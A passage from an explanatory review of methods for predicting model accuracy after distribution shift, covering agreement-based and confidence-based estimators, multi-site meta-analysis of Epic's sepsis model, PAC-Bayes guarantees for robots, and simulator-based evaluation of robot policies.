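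Boglioni and colleagues tested only one task. They compared versions of the same model within short training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Products from different vendors would differ more in robustness, and those differences might be more consistent. Still, the results mean that a vendor who reports success at one other hospital should explain why the new hospital would be affected by the same kind of change.

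### Inferring the line from agreement

Fitting the line normally requires target labels for several models, but Baek and colleagues found a way to do it without them. They measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels, and compared each pair's agreement on the training distribution with its agreement on the target. For neural networks, agreements fell on a line after the probit transform when accuracies did, and only then, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

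Suppose the vendor has three neural networks trained on the same patients, one of which has an error rate of 12%. One pair of networks agrees on 90% of training scans and 85% of the new hospital's scans. Another pair agrees on 80% and 75%. After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.02. Applying the same line to the accuracy of the network with the 12% error rate gives a predicted error rate of 17.1% at the new hospital. With only three networks, the third pair is the only check on whether the agreement rates fall on a line.

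A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular models whose accuracy the evaluator wants to know. If both lines have slope a and the same intercept, then for any two models

average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(in-distribution agreement)]

The evaluator can calculate the right side of the equation without target labels. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three models give enough to solve for each model's accuracy. A developer with only one model can use versions saved during its training. Baek and colleagues tried this on two tests and got average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for separately trained models.

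The method needs models that make different mistakes. This is a problem for foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets and then adapt with a little further training. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of making varied copies from a single foundation model: starting the final layer from random values, shuffling the order of the training examples, and giving each copy a different tenth of the data.

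The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the copies had random final layers. Copies trained on shuffled or different data agreed with each other almost as often on the target as on the training distribution, so the predicted fall in accuracy was too small. On deliberately corrupted photographs, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different data. On questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, respectively.

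For language tasks, Saxena and colleagues could also combine different foundation models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, because they all fell on the same line after fine-tuning. These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy without fine-tuning, so the method is of limited use for general chatbots that people use without fine-tuning.

### Counting confident answers

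Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, needs only one model. It sets a confidence cut-off so that, on the training distribution, the share of cases below the cut-off equals the model's error rate. The share of target cases above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy.

Here is an example with ten scans from each hospital. The model is wrong about two of the labelled scans, marked with asterisks.

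| Scans | The model's confidence in its answer |
|---|---|
| Training hospital, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90\*, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58\* |
| New hospital, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.67, 0.61, 0.55 |

The error rate at the training hospital is 20%, so the cut-off must leave two of its ten scans below it. A cut-off of 0.70 does this. Three of the new hospital's ten scans fall below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy there is 70%.

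Of the two labelled scans below the cut-off, one is a mistake and the other is a correct answer with a confidence of 0.66. The model's other mistake has a confidence of 0.90, so it falls above the cut-off. The number of scans below the cut-off still equals the number of mistakes, because the low-confidence correct answer offsets the high-confidence mistake. ATC relies on these two kinds of case staying equally common in the target.

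A simpler method averages the model's confidence over the target cases. The shadow model could use the training frequencies as its confidence, which would be two thirds for patients with a shadow and 18/19 for those without. Its average confidence at the new hospital would then be 82.1%, for an estimated error rate of 17.9%. This is the same estimate as under covariate shift, because averaging assumes that predictions made with a given confidence are as accurate in the target as in training. That assumption tends to fail for neural networks, which often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. ATC, however, works poorly for the shadow model because the model has only two levels of confidence. Any cut-off puts nobody, everybody, or all the patients with a shadow below it, and none of these proportions matches an error rate of 12%.

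Baek and colleagues compared ATC with ALine-D on the same models. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of variation in agreement that the line accounted for.

| Target data | Fit of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 99.7% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 photographs | 99.6% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 photographs | 99.3% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
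| Satellite images | 99.5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 22.6% | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs | 42.4% | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Both methods work well on the first four and badly on the last two. With ALine-D, the evaluator can see the poor fit before using the estimate. However, the estimate can still be wrong when the fit is good. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement fell almost perfectly on a line, but that line differed slightly from the one for accuracy, and the average error was almost four points.

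For fine-tuned foundation models, Saxena and colleagues found a bigger difference between the methods on some tasks. On questions about Amazon reviews, ATC was off by 24% of the true score and ALine-D by 3.6%. ATC did better on ImageNetV2, where it was off by 3.0% and ALine-D by 8.4%. The researchers left out shifts where agreement did not fit a line closely, which favoured ALine-D.

### Why large drops are hard to predict

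Both methods detect a problem only if it shows in the model's outputs. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, they therefore miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

If a model's outputs reflect only part of a change, an estimate based on them will miss some of the drop in accuracy. ATC is too optimistic when confident mistakes outnumber unconfident correct answers. This could happen at a hospital whose scanner prints a mark that the model has learned to associate with illness, because the model would make many confident mistakes there.

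Garg and colleagues describe a simpler case in which the model relies on one reliable feature and one spurious one. ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much the link between the spurious feature and the label changes. But it can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature has a narrower range in the target, because clearer cases disappear and a larger share of the remaining ones are near the model's decision boundary.

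The ATC experiments included tests on new kinds of object within familiar classes. For example, a model trained to recognise dogs might be tested on breeds absent from its training data. With its better-performing confidence score, ATC had an average error of 6.6 to 18.3 points on these tests across four datasets, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points on the same datasets with familiar kinds of object. Its average error was 0.8 points on naturally collected variants of ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark.

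These averages ignore the direction of the error, but other tests suggest that the estimates are often too optimistic, which is the dangerous direction. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the true error rate was usually higher than ATC's estimate. Baek and colleagues found that ATC was generally inaccurate for models that did poorly on the target. The evidence therefore suggests that estimates are too optimistic when the true drop is large, though these comparisons do not establish how quickly the optimism grows with the drop. A hospital that receives an estimate of 15% should not treat it as equally likely to be too high or too low.

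### Newer methods, with and without target data

One response to a model's misplaced confidence is to ask a second model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a general image model such as CLIP as a reference. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

1. Rescale the reference model's confidence on the target images so that its answers match those of the model under test as closely as possible.
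2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, with more weight on whichever model is more confident.
3. Score each of the tested model's answers by how well its probabilities match this average.
4. Choose a cut-off for the score on labelled training-distribution data, as in ATC, and apply it to the target.

Across 18 groups of shifts, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best earlier method. FRAP was the most accurate method on six of the 18 groups. On handwritten digits its average error was 12.4 points, while a simple method based on changes in confidence was off by 2.0.

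The reference model accounts for only part of the result. When Li and colleagues replaced it with random probabilities, the average error rose to just 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. They note that FRAP's accuracy depends on how well the reference model performs on the new images. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures and captions, so a hospital would need evidence that a reference model works on its scans.

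ATC's average error varies a good deal between studies. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Garg and colleagues reported an average error of about four points, while Li and colleagues found about 14. The two studies used different set-ups, and Li and colleagues included models saved at various stages of training. An evaluator therefore needs results on similar models, as well as similar shifts, to judge how far to trust an estimate. At the new hospital, even an average error of 6.5 points would exceed the four-point gap between the model's error rate in training and the limit.

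Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that uses no target data at all. It measures whether a model gives similar outputs for images that should mean roughly the same thing, such as two X-rays of one patient at different times. The score is

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference between paired images) / (average squared difference between random images)

If a model's outputs have an average squared difference of 0.02 for X-rays of the same patient and 0.10 for X-rays of different patients, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the outputs depend mostly on the patient and little on differences between scans of the same patient.

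Mahbub and Biswas calculated the score for 44 chest X-ray models using images from one American source. They compared the models' ranking by score with their ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on images from other sources, which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three external collections. On a fourth, which covered only pneumonia, it was 0.31, and rose to 0.66 when the score used only the models' pneumonia outputs. For 27 models for everyday photographs, a version of the score had rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 on five shifted test sets.

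A developer with labelled training data can more simply rank the models by their in-distribution AUROC. This worked slightly better on the chest X-rays, with an average rank correlation of 0.727 across the four collections, compared with 0.715 for STAMP. But the STAMP score does add information, because among models with similar in-distribution AUROC, those with higher scores tended to do better on the one external collection where the authors report this check (a partial correlation of 0.55).

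STAMP also ranked models much better than ATC and agreement-on-the-line, whose average correlations were 0.38 and 0.32. Garg and colleagues designed ATC to estimate a model's accuracy, not to rank models by AUROC, so this comparison provides little evidence about how good its accuracy estimates are.

The new hospital cannot learn from a ranking whether any of the models meets the 16% limit. Mahbub and Biswas derive an approximate formula for an upper bound on error based on the score, under assumptions that include covariate shift. Its main term is 4 × (1 − STAMP)/STAMP. For the highest-scoring chest X-ray model, with a score of 0.805, this term is 97%, before the formula adds anything for the difference between hospitals.

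A model can also score high because it relies on a spurious feature that stays the same across a patient's X-rays, such as a sign of which clinic the patient attends. Its outputs for that patient may be stable even if the feature is uninformative at another hospital. Mahbub and Biswas found one model whose outputs were unusually stable on the original patients but whose ranking was much worse on the Vietnamese collection. Because STAMP never uses data from the new hospital, it gives a model the same score for every hospital, even if the model's error rate would be 12% at one and 40% at another.

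## Treating deployment settings as a sample or as a worst-case set

A vendor that sells a model to many hospitals needs to estimate how it will perform at hospitals where it has not been tested. The vendor can treat hospitals as draws from a population and estimate the share where the model will succeed. Or it can set a limit on how far a hospital's data may differ from the training distribution and calculate the highest possible error rate within that limit. Sampling gives a probability but requires results from many hospitals. The worst-case calculation requires results only from the training distribution, but someone has to justify the limit.

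### The number of hospitals limits the claim

To state success in a given share of settings precisely, Eastwood and colleagues use two numbers, a limit t on the error rate and a share α. A model generalises with risk t at level α if

Pr(error rate at a randomly drawn setting ≤ t) ≥ α

Suppose a vendor tests its model at 20 randomly chosen hospitals, counts an error rate above 16% as a failure, and finds no failures. Each hospital counts as a single test case, so by the formula for a run without failures, the vendor can state with 95% confidence that the model fails at no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9% of hospitals. This limit is the same whether each hospital contributed 500 patients or 500,000. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a failure, and a single failure among the first 20 would raise it to 21.6%.

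The number of patients does affect how reliable a pass at one hospital is. If each hospital's test has a 5% chance of passing a model that is above the limit there, the 13.9% becomes 14.6%. Eastwood and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind that assumes nothing about the type of shift. More cases per setting make the estimated error rates more accurate, but only more settings make the level α more accurate, and a precise α requires many of them.

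The vendor also has to draw its hospitals at random from the population it wants to serve, but its first customers may all be large teaching hospitals with new scanners. Hospitals in one chain may share equipment and procedures, so 20 of them could provide much less information than 20 hospitals drawn independently.

If the vendor used the observed error rates alone, it would be assuming that no future hospital will be worse than the worst so far. Eastwood and colleagues replace each observed rate with a small bell curve and add the curves together, which leaves some probability for worse results. That probability depends on the width of the curves, and a handful of hospitals provides little evidence for choosing it.

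### Predicting performance at a new hospital

Recording only whether each hospital passed discards information about how well the model did there. Medical researchers often use a random-effects meta-analysis instead. It assumes that each site has its own true performance, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each site's measured result also contains some sampling error. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives an approximate prediction interval for a new site:

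estimated μ ± t × √(estimated τ² + squared standard error of the estimated μ)

Here t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites. For a 95% interval, t is 2.26 with 11 sites and 4.30 with four.

The company Epic sells patient-record software that includes a model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 outside tests of the model's first version, covering more than 900,000 patients. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the 11 tests gave 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72.

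Each result has a sampling error below 0.01, so almost all of the spread reflects real differences, and the sites can have equal weight in a simple calculation:

1. The mean is 0.648 and the standard deviation between sites is 0.063.
2. The standard error of the mean is 0.063/√11 = 0.019.
3. The half-width of the interval is 2.26 × √(0.063² + 0.019²) = 0.149.

The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from 0.50 to 0.80. Patel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average across sites, which is much narrower but does not describe any particular hospital. Testing more patients at the same 11 sites would hardly change the prediction interval.

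The same distribution gives the probability that a model's performance at a new site will reach a threshold. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* derives such a distribution for a risk model in a new group of patients. In the Epic example, a new site has about a 22% chance of an AUROC of at least 0.70 and about a 6% chance of at least 0.76, the bottom of the range Epic had reported from its own three sites.

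Later results provide a rough check on this interval. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the first version in the background at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so at least one was above the interval. Part of the discrepancy may be due to differences between studies in how they define sepsis and choose patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites earlier validations that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

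The 11 sites were also a poor sample of American hospitals. Nine belonged to one network, and the other two results both came from the University of Michigan. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009) warns that a prediction applies only to a new study that is "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones. Formally, the studies should be exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes the new study from the others. A rural hospital in another state may not meet this condition.

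Even when sites are exchangeable, a 95% prediction interval may not cover 95% of them. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses with known true effects. With five studies and fairly large differences between them, about 60% of the intervals from one method covered more than 99% of the true effects. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. An evaluator has only one interval and cannot tell which kind it is. Coverage varies less as studies are added, but the intervals became consistently accurate only with a very large number of studies, such as 100.

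Counting the sites correctly can also be difficult. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. Several of the studies reused the same public databases, so the 34 reports did not represent 34 separate groups of patients.

### An updated model at four health systems

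Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
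| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But the formula above, applied to these four AUROCs, gives a prediction interval from 0.65 to 1.09, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Analysts often avoid this by calculating the interval for ln[A/(1 − A)], where A is the AUROC, and converting it back. That gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.98. Even with more than 200,000 visits at four sites, this method therefore does not rule out a fifth site where the model is no better than guessing. A doctor might reasonably be more optimistic, but would need to base that on knowledge of the model and the hospitals.

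Two sites with similar AUROCs may still need different cut-offs. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A model can therefore have a good AUROC at a hospital and still fail a success criterion that specifies a cut-off.

Some of the variation may be predictable. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The two sites with the most sepsis had the lowest AUROCs. In Patel and colleagues' data, the first version also did worst at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%. If such features explain the differences, a vendor that knows a hospital's features could make a narrower prediction for it, but four health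 systems are too few to separate the features' effects.

### Guarantees for robots in new environments

Robotics researchers can often collect or simulate far more settings than a hospital vendor can. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) uses this to guarantee how often a robot will succeed in environments it has not encountered. In the main example, a simulated vehicle must drive past 20 to 40 cylinders without hitting one. Its policy is the rule that turns distance readings in 20 directions into steering.

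The method needs the following inputs:

- N training environments, drawn independently from the same distribution as the future ones.
- A cost between 0 and 1 for each run, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
- A prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies that the designer chooses before seeing the training environments.
- An allowed probability δ that the guarantee is wrong.

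Training returns a second distribution over policies, P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. The bound includes it because a policy chosen to suit the training environments tends to perform better in them than in new ones. This correction is larger when the training data had more influence on the choice.

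With 50 candidate policies and a prior that gives each the same probability, the divergence cannot exceed ln 50, about 3.9. For N = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the square-root term then adds at most eight percentage points to the collision rate. Majumdar and colleagues calculated their final guarantees with a tighter version of the bound and compared them with success in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
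|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantees held and were close enough to the measured results to be useful. When the researchers let training adjust the policy freely, 100 environments gave a better robot but a weaker guarantee, with 92.5% measured success and 77.6% guaranteed. A developer could instead fix the policy and test it in fresh environments. With 1,000 fresh environments and the same 8.8% collision rate, the upper limit on collisions would be about 11%, slightly better than the 12.1% in the table. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same 1,000 environments for both training and the guarantee.

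Because each run ends in either success or collision, the guaranteed limit on the average penalty is also a limit on the share of runs in new environments that end in collision. This doesn't hold when a run can receive a partial penalty. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) penalised a simulated drone by the fraction of 12 planned manoeuvres that it failed to complete. With 4,480 environments, they guaranteed that this fraction would average at most 16.8%, and they measured 13.9%. They describe this as successful navigation of at least 83% of new environments, but a drone that crashed late in every environment could have the same average.

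Tests on real robots have agreed with the guarantees, but the tests were small. Majumdar and colleagues used simulated environments to guarantee a drone a success rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. That result is consistent with true success rates from about 68% to 99%. Agarwal and colleagues guaranteed that a robot arm would lift at least 94.6% of new mugs, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. Those 30 attempts used only ten mugs, so they covered only ten new settings. Both guarantees apply to the real robot only if the simulation reproduces what matters about the real task.

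### The worst case within a chosen distance

All of these methods assume that future settings come from the same population as past ones. A worst-case guarantee drops this assumption and covers every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. One common measure is the total variation distance, d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A mistake by the model is an event, so its probability can differ by at most d:

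error under Q ≤ error under P + d

The shadow model has an error rate of 12% in training, so its error rate is guaranteed to stay within the 16% limit only up to d = 0.04. No better guarantee is possible from d alone, because if 40 of every 1,000 patients changed from healthy without a shadow to ill without a shadow, the distance would be 0.04 and the error rate would be exactly 16%.

For the shadow example, d is the sum of the increases in the four cells of the patient table. Under label shift, ill patients with a shadow rise from 16% to 40% of the total and ill patients without one from 4% to 10%, so d = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The table compares label shift with two other explanations of the new hospital's scans.

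| What changed at the new hospital | Distance d | Guaranteed upper limit | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.30 | 42% | 15% |
| Covariate shift | 0.21 | 33% | 17.9% |
| Dirt on the scanner | 0.21 | 33% | 31% |

The model passes at the most distant of the three settings and fails at the other two. Distance measures how much has changed, but the error rate depends on whether the change falls on patients the model gets wrong. The guarantee has to allow for the case where the entire change falls on those patients. The dirty scanner comes close to that case, because almost every false shadow causes a false alarm.

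Majumdar and colleagues extended their robot guarantees in the same way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the environments could shift. They trained the vehicle among mostly small obstacles and tested it where all sizes were equally common, which increased the average obstacle radius by 11 centimetres. With 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed 80.3% success for every shift up to that size and measured 91.8% for the shift they had made. The guarantee for the original obstacles, with no shift, was 93.0%. Doubling the number of environments raised the robust guarantee only to 81.5%, because more data from the original distribution do not reduce a future shift. Under a shift of the same size (a divergence of 0.0819), the shadow model's error rate could rise to about 27%.

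### Choosing the distance

In the obstacle experiment, the researchers chose both distributions of obstacle sizes, so they could calculate the exact divergence between them. A hospital can't calculate the divergence for its patients, because it depends on their diagnoses as well as their scans.

Unlabelled scans can still show that a proposed distance is too small. At the new hospital, the share of scans with a shadow differs from the training share by 21 points, so d is at least 0.21 whatever the diagnoses are. For real images, an evaluator can train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' scans apart. If its accuracy is a on new scans, half from each hospital, then d is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Guessing the hospital from the shadow alone is right 60.5% of the time, which gives the same bound of 0.21. Unlabelled scans cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves the distribution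 of scans unchanged.

A vendor might justify its choice of distance with data from earlier hospitals, for example by measuring d at 20 of them and taking the largest value. Measuring d requires confirmed diagnoses, which the vendor could also use to measure the model's error rates directly. The 13.9% limit still applies, because up to that share of new hospitals could be further away than the largest of the 20 distances.

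Another option is to restrict the kind of change as well as its size. An expert might assume that patients' ages vary between hospitals but that illness at any given age looks the same in all of them. The worst case over such changes is usually much milder, because the set no longer includes arbitrary changes to the diagnoses. Eastwood and colleagues object that structural assumptions like this are often hard to justify and impossible to test.

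Reporting the largest distance at which the guarantee holds may be more useful than choosing a distance in advance. For the shadow model that distance is 0.04, and the scans alone show that the new hospital is beyond it. This guarantee therefore cannot establish that the model will work there, so the vendor needs stronger assumptions or some diagnoses from the hospital.

### When the past is a poor sample of the future

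Conditions also change over time, and a vendor that has sampled many hospitals may have seen few of those changes. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that switches between a calm state and a crisis state. If the model's error rate within each state stays the same, then

future error − past error = (future crisis share − past crisis share) × (error in crisis − error in calm)

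Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% in ordinary weeks and 40% during an epidemic, and 5% of its test patients came from epidemic weeks. Its measured error rate is 11.5%. If 30% of next year's patients come from epidemic weeks, the error rate will rise by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, to 19%.

A crisis does no harm if the model performs equally well in normal and crisis conditions. Patel and colleagues' review includes another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. At the University of Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 both for patients with COVID-19 and for those without. A different study, of 500 COVID-19 patients, found an AUROC of 0.63. A vendor with only the Michigan results could have concluded too quickly that the pandemic did not affect the model's performance.

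Poudel used 25 years of daily prices from ten stock indices to test how well the change in the share of crisis days explains changes in error. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. The predicted penalty was the change in the crisis share multiplied by a measure of how easily a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days. When Poudel calculated the penalty using the actual crisis share in the test years, it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. When Poudel estimated it from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero.

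The 0.73 partly follows from the method, because Poudel calculated the change in error from the same past and future crisis shares as the penalty. The calculation also leaves out any change in error within each state. The failed forecast is more informative, though a better forecast might have helped more. Poudel used the probability of moving from calm to crisis on the next day instead of the crisis share over two years. If markets enter a crisis after 1% of calm days and leave it after 3% of crisis days, they are in crisis a quarter of the time in the long run, far more than the 1% probability of entering one.

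Any forecast would still have few changes of state to learn from. With those same rates, 2,000 trading days amount to only eight nearly independent blocks under Poudel's method for dependent data. The problem is worse if the training data contain no crisis, because two worlds with different crises can then produce identical training data. Poudel proves that every learning method does worse than the best possible model in at least one of those worlds, by an amount that more calm data cannot reduce.

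If the vendor with 20 successful hospitals ran all its tests in one quiet year, it has 20 draws from the population of hospitals but only one from the population of years. The 13.9% limit then applies only to hospitals in conditions like that year's. A distance measured between hospitals in the same year would also leave out any changes that an epidemic causes at all of them at once.

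## Simulating the deployment

An evaluator can also simulate the target setting, run the model in the simulation and count the failures. The count is a good forecast only if the simulation behaves like the real setting, so someone has to compare the two afterwards. Researchers have done this for robots, using simulated rooms and objects, and for chatbots, using conversations from an earlier model.

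### Running a robot policy in a simulator

A robot's policy takes in camera images, usually with an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl", and returns commands for the motors. In a simulated trial, software replaces the robot and its surroundings. The policy receives an image, returns a command and receives a new image that shows what the command would have done. This repeats until the task is completed or time runs out. Simulated trials take little labor, whereas someone has to put the objects back in place after every real one.

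Two kinds of software can produce the new image. A physics simulator stores the shape, mass and friction of each object, calculates how the objects move and draws the result. Someone has to model each object and measure or guess its properties. A video model predicts the next frames from earlier frames and the robot's planned movements, based on what usually followed in its training videos. It can start from a photograph of the scene, but it sometimes generates impossible events, such as an object appearing from nowhere.

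In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video model to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate the views from the robot's four cameras together. They ran each policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in eight-second generated videos and on the real robot, and people judged whether the videos showed success. The success rates in the videos ranked the policies accurately but were lower than those on the real robot.

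The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to change photographs of ordinary scenes, adding a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would lower the success rate least, the new background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real results largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates across the conditions. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

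The simulator also helped the team find dangerous behaviour. The policy moved the gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The robot did the same things in real versions of these scenes. This use of a simulator does not depend on accurate success rates, because a real trial can confirm each failure.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automated the scoring as well. Eight policies acted in 4,186 generated videos that started from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares robot policies across many places and tasks. The language model GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on the real leaderboard. This took 100 hours on an H100, an AI chip.

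The correlation of 0.989 is for a score that measures progress and gives partial credit when the video model makes an error, such as an object falling apart after the robot touches it. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation was 0.901. With only eight policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.54 to 0.98.

### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

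Simulated and real success rates can correlate perfectly even when every prediction is wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real trials, but in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1, yet each prediction is 40 percentage points too low. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best of the three policies, but a factory that requires at least 60% success would wrongly reject the two that qualify.

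*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges simulators mainly by whether they preserve the ranking of policies and the pattern of their failures, and less by how closely simulated success rates match real ones. Several recent simulators do well by the first standard but predict success rates poorly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes from photographs, picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 points. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35% of real trials and 73.75% of simulated ones.

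In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did 9 to 31 points better in simulation than on the real robot. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. The paper recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds on real ones.

That advice would not work for every simulator. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones, although the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. The gap was larger on a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), where three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials but in 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. An evaluator therefore has to compare a new simulator with real trials just to learn whether its success rates are too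 high or too low.

Errors in scoring can have the same effect. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cites a test of thirteen automated judges of robot trials. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If a judge scored 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed in 72% of trials, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed in 28%. The judge would preserve the ranking because its error rates are the same for both policies. If it were more lenient towards one policy's style of movement, it could reverse the ranking too. In about 100 of RoboWorld's videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than people's on the five-point scale.

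Many of these studies measure ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the evaluator finds the others that the simulator ranks incorrectly relative to it, and records the largest gap in real success rates among those pairs. The measure is the average of these gaps over all policies. In the ninth YUBI-Real2Sim comparison it is only 0.05, because the two policies' real success rates differed by five points. The measure also ignores ties in real success rates, so SimFoundry scored a perfect 0 on stacking dishes even though its simulated success rates differed by 30 points for two policies that did equally well in reality.

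Simulators can misrank policies that have similar success rates. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five policies' results in a physics simulator with their published results on real robots. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60. If there were no ties, this means the simulator put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.064, so the mistakes were mostly between policies with similar success rates.

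It also matters what the researchers compared the simulator with. *BWM* (2026) compared six video models with another simulator and found correlations from 0.483 to 0.986, but these do not show how well any of the six predicts a real robot's results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used real robots and found strong correlations on four tasks. However, the starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution, so the result is only weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

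Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating theatre. The policies' scores in these simulated places had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method could help to test robots before they are sent to such places. But no real robot attempted the tasks there, and a simulator that ignored the new surroundings would also have produced a ranking close to the one for ordinary settings.

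### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

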